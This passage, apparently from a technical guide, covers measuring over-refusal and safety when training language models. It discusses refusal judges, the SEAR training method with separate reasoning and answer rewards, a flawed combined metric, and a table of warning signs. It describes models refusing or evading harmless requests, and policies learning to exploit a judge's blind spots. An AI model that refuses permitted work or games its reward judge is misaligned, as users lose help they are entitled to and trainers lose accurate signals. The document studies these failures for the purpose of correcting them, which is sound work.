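With the safety instructions, the judge overstated by 17 points how often the model answered OKTest prompts. That error is larger than the 10-point rise in over-refusal on XSTest that ShallowDefend's rule reward caused in Llama. The judge had been 98% accurate with the same instructions on 120 examples of compliance and refusal, so high accuracy on one validation set doesn't guarantee accuracy on borderline replies.

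Most of the trouble comes from replies that look cooperative but withhold what the user wanted, or that apologise before giving an ordinary answer. When asked how to shoot a goal in football, one model apologised, said it had no physical abilities, and then offered some general tips, which counts as a refusal under the strict criteria.

Five graduate students each labeled 110 different responses, so there is no measure of how often two people would agree. All 550 responses came from one model. A trainer should repeat the check on responses from both policies being compared, since a judge that overlooks evasive replies will favour the policy that writes more of them.

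### Combining safety and compliance in one number

Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, show one way to handle credit assignment without a tree. They train a 1.5-billion-parameter model, SEAR, to consider the harmful reading of a request while reasoning and then give a safe answer. On harmful prompts, they reward the reasoning for exploring harmful ideas, up to a cap, and the answer for being safe. On harmless prompts, they reward helpfulness.

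Adding the two rewards and applying the sum to the whole output failed. The answers soon became as safe as they could be, but further training made the reasoning more harmful, even on harmless prompts, and helpfulness fell. Excluding outputs whose answers were already safe made the reasoning less harmful, because safe answers and safe reasoning tend to go together. Training worked once GRPO calculated separate advantages for the reasoning and the answer, using flat groups of eight outputs. Tree search should have to outperform this low-compute method, although the method assigns credit only to two large segments, not to individual steps.

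SEAR scored 0.930 on a measure that combines safety (the share of attacks, of two kinds, that failed) and compliance (the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model did not refuse). The same training scored 0.892 with a reward only for the final answer and 0.910 with summed rewards. A 7-billion-parameter model from *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* scored 0.909.

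The measure is the quadratic mean of the safety rate $s$ and the compliance rate $c$:

$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2 + c^2}{2}}$$

This is a poor choice for detecting over-refusal. A model that refuses everything has $s = 1$ and $c = 0$, and scores 0.71. The formula also favours lopsided results, since a model with rates of 1 and 0.8 scores 0.906 while a model with 0.9 on both scores 0.900. The harmonic mean, $2sc/(s+c)$, would give 0.889 to the model with rates of 1 and 0.8, and 0 to the model that refuses everything.

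Kim and Kumar trained each version four times and averaged the four models' weights. This makes the final models more stable but hides how much the score varies between runs, so the 0.02 lead over summed rewards is uncertain. All versions used the same training data. Half of it was harmless, and a tenth of that half came from a set designed to provoke over-refusal. STAIR and ShallowDefend seem to have lacked such prompts, and any new comparison should include them in training.

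It is better to report the rates of harmful answers and of refusals of harmless requests separately. Suppose the tree-trained policy answers harmfully 15% of the time and refuses 20% of harmless requests, while the baseline's figures are 20% and 10%. Neither policy is clearly better. The trainer can increase the weight on safety in the baseline's reward until the baseline also answers harmfully 15% of the time, then compare how often the two policies refuse harmless requests. If the baseline still refuses fewer than 20% of them, the tree search was not worth the extra compute.

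### Warning signs

Some problems show up before the final comparison. The table lists signs to look for during training and testing.

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The training judge's scores rise, but another judge's do not | The policy is learning to write what the training judge misses | Have people label a sample of the responses that the training judge passes |
| Most groups or sibling branches have identical scores | The prompts are too clear-cut, or the judge gives only yes-or-no verdicts | Add borderline prompts and try the judge's probabilities as the reward |
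| The tree wins for a given number of answers but loses for a given amount of compute | The judge scores too much unfinished text | Give the whole budget to independent sampling, then try a tree that scores only endings |
| A wider search finds higher scores but not safer answers | The search is selecting the judge's errors | Score the best branches again from fresh rollouts and have people read them |
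| Early scores do not match verdicts on finished answers | The guide learned only from complete responses | Measure the correlation at several points in the answer |
| Nearly all harmful requests get a refusal, and so do many harmless ones | Training has too few harmless requests that sound dangerous, or its refusals share a stock phrase | Test both halves of XSTest and count repeated openings |
| The refusal judge reports high compliance, but people find the answers evasive | The judge's instructions are about harm, not refusal | Compare its verdicts with human labels on both policies' responses |
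| Early reasoning steps become vague | Backup is penalising accurate steps for later mistakes | Run the same kinds of step on harmless requests and compare helpfulness |
| The gain appears only on attacks like those in training | The policy has adapted to one source of prompts | Test on a type of attack that training left out |
| The winner changes when training is repeated | The difference is within normal variation between runs | Train each version several times and report the range |
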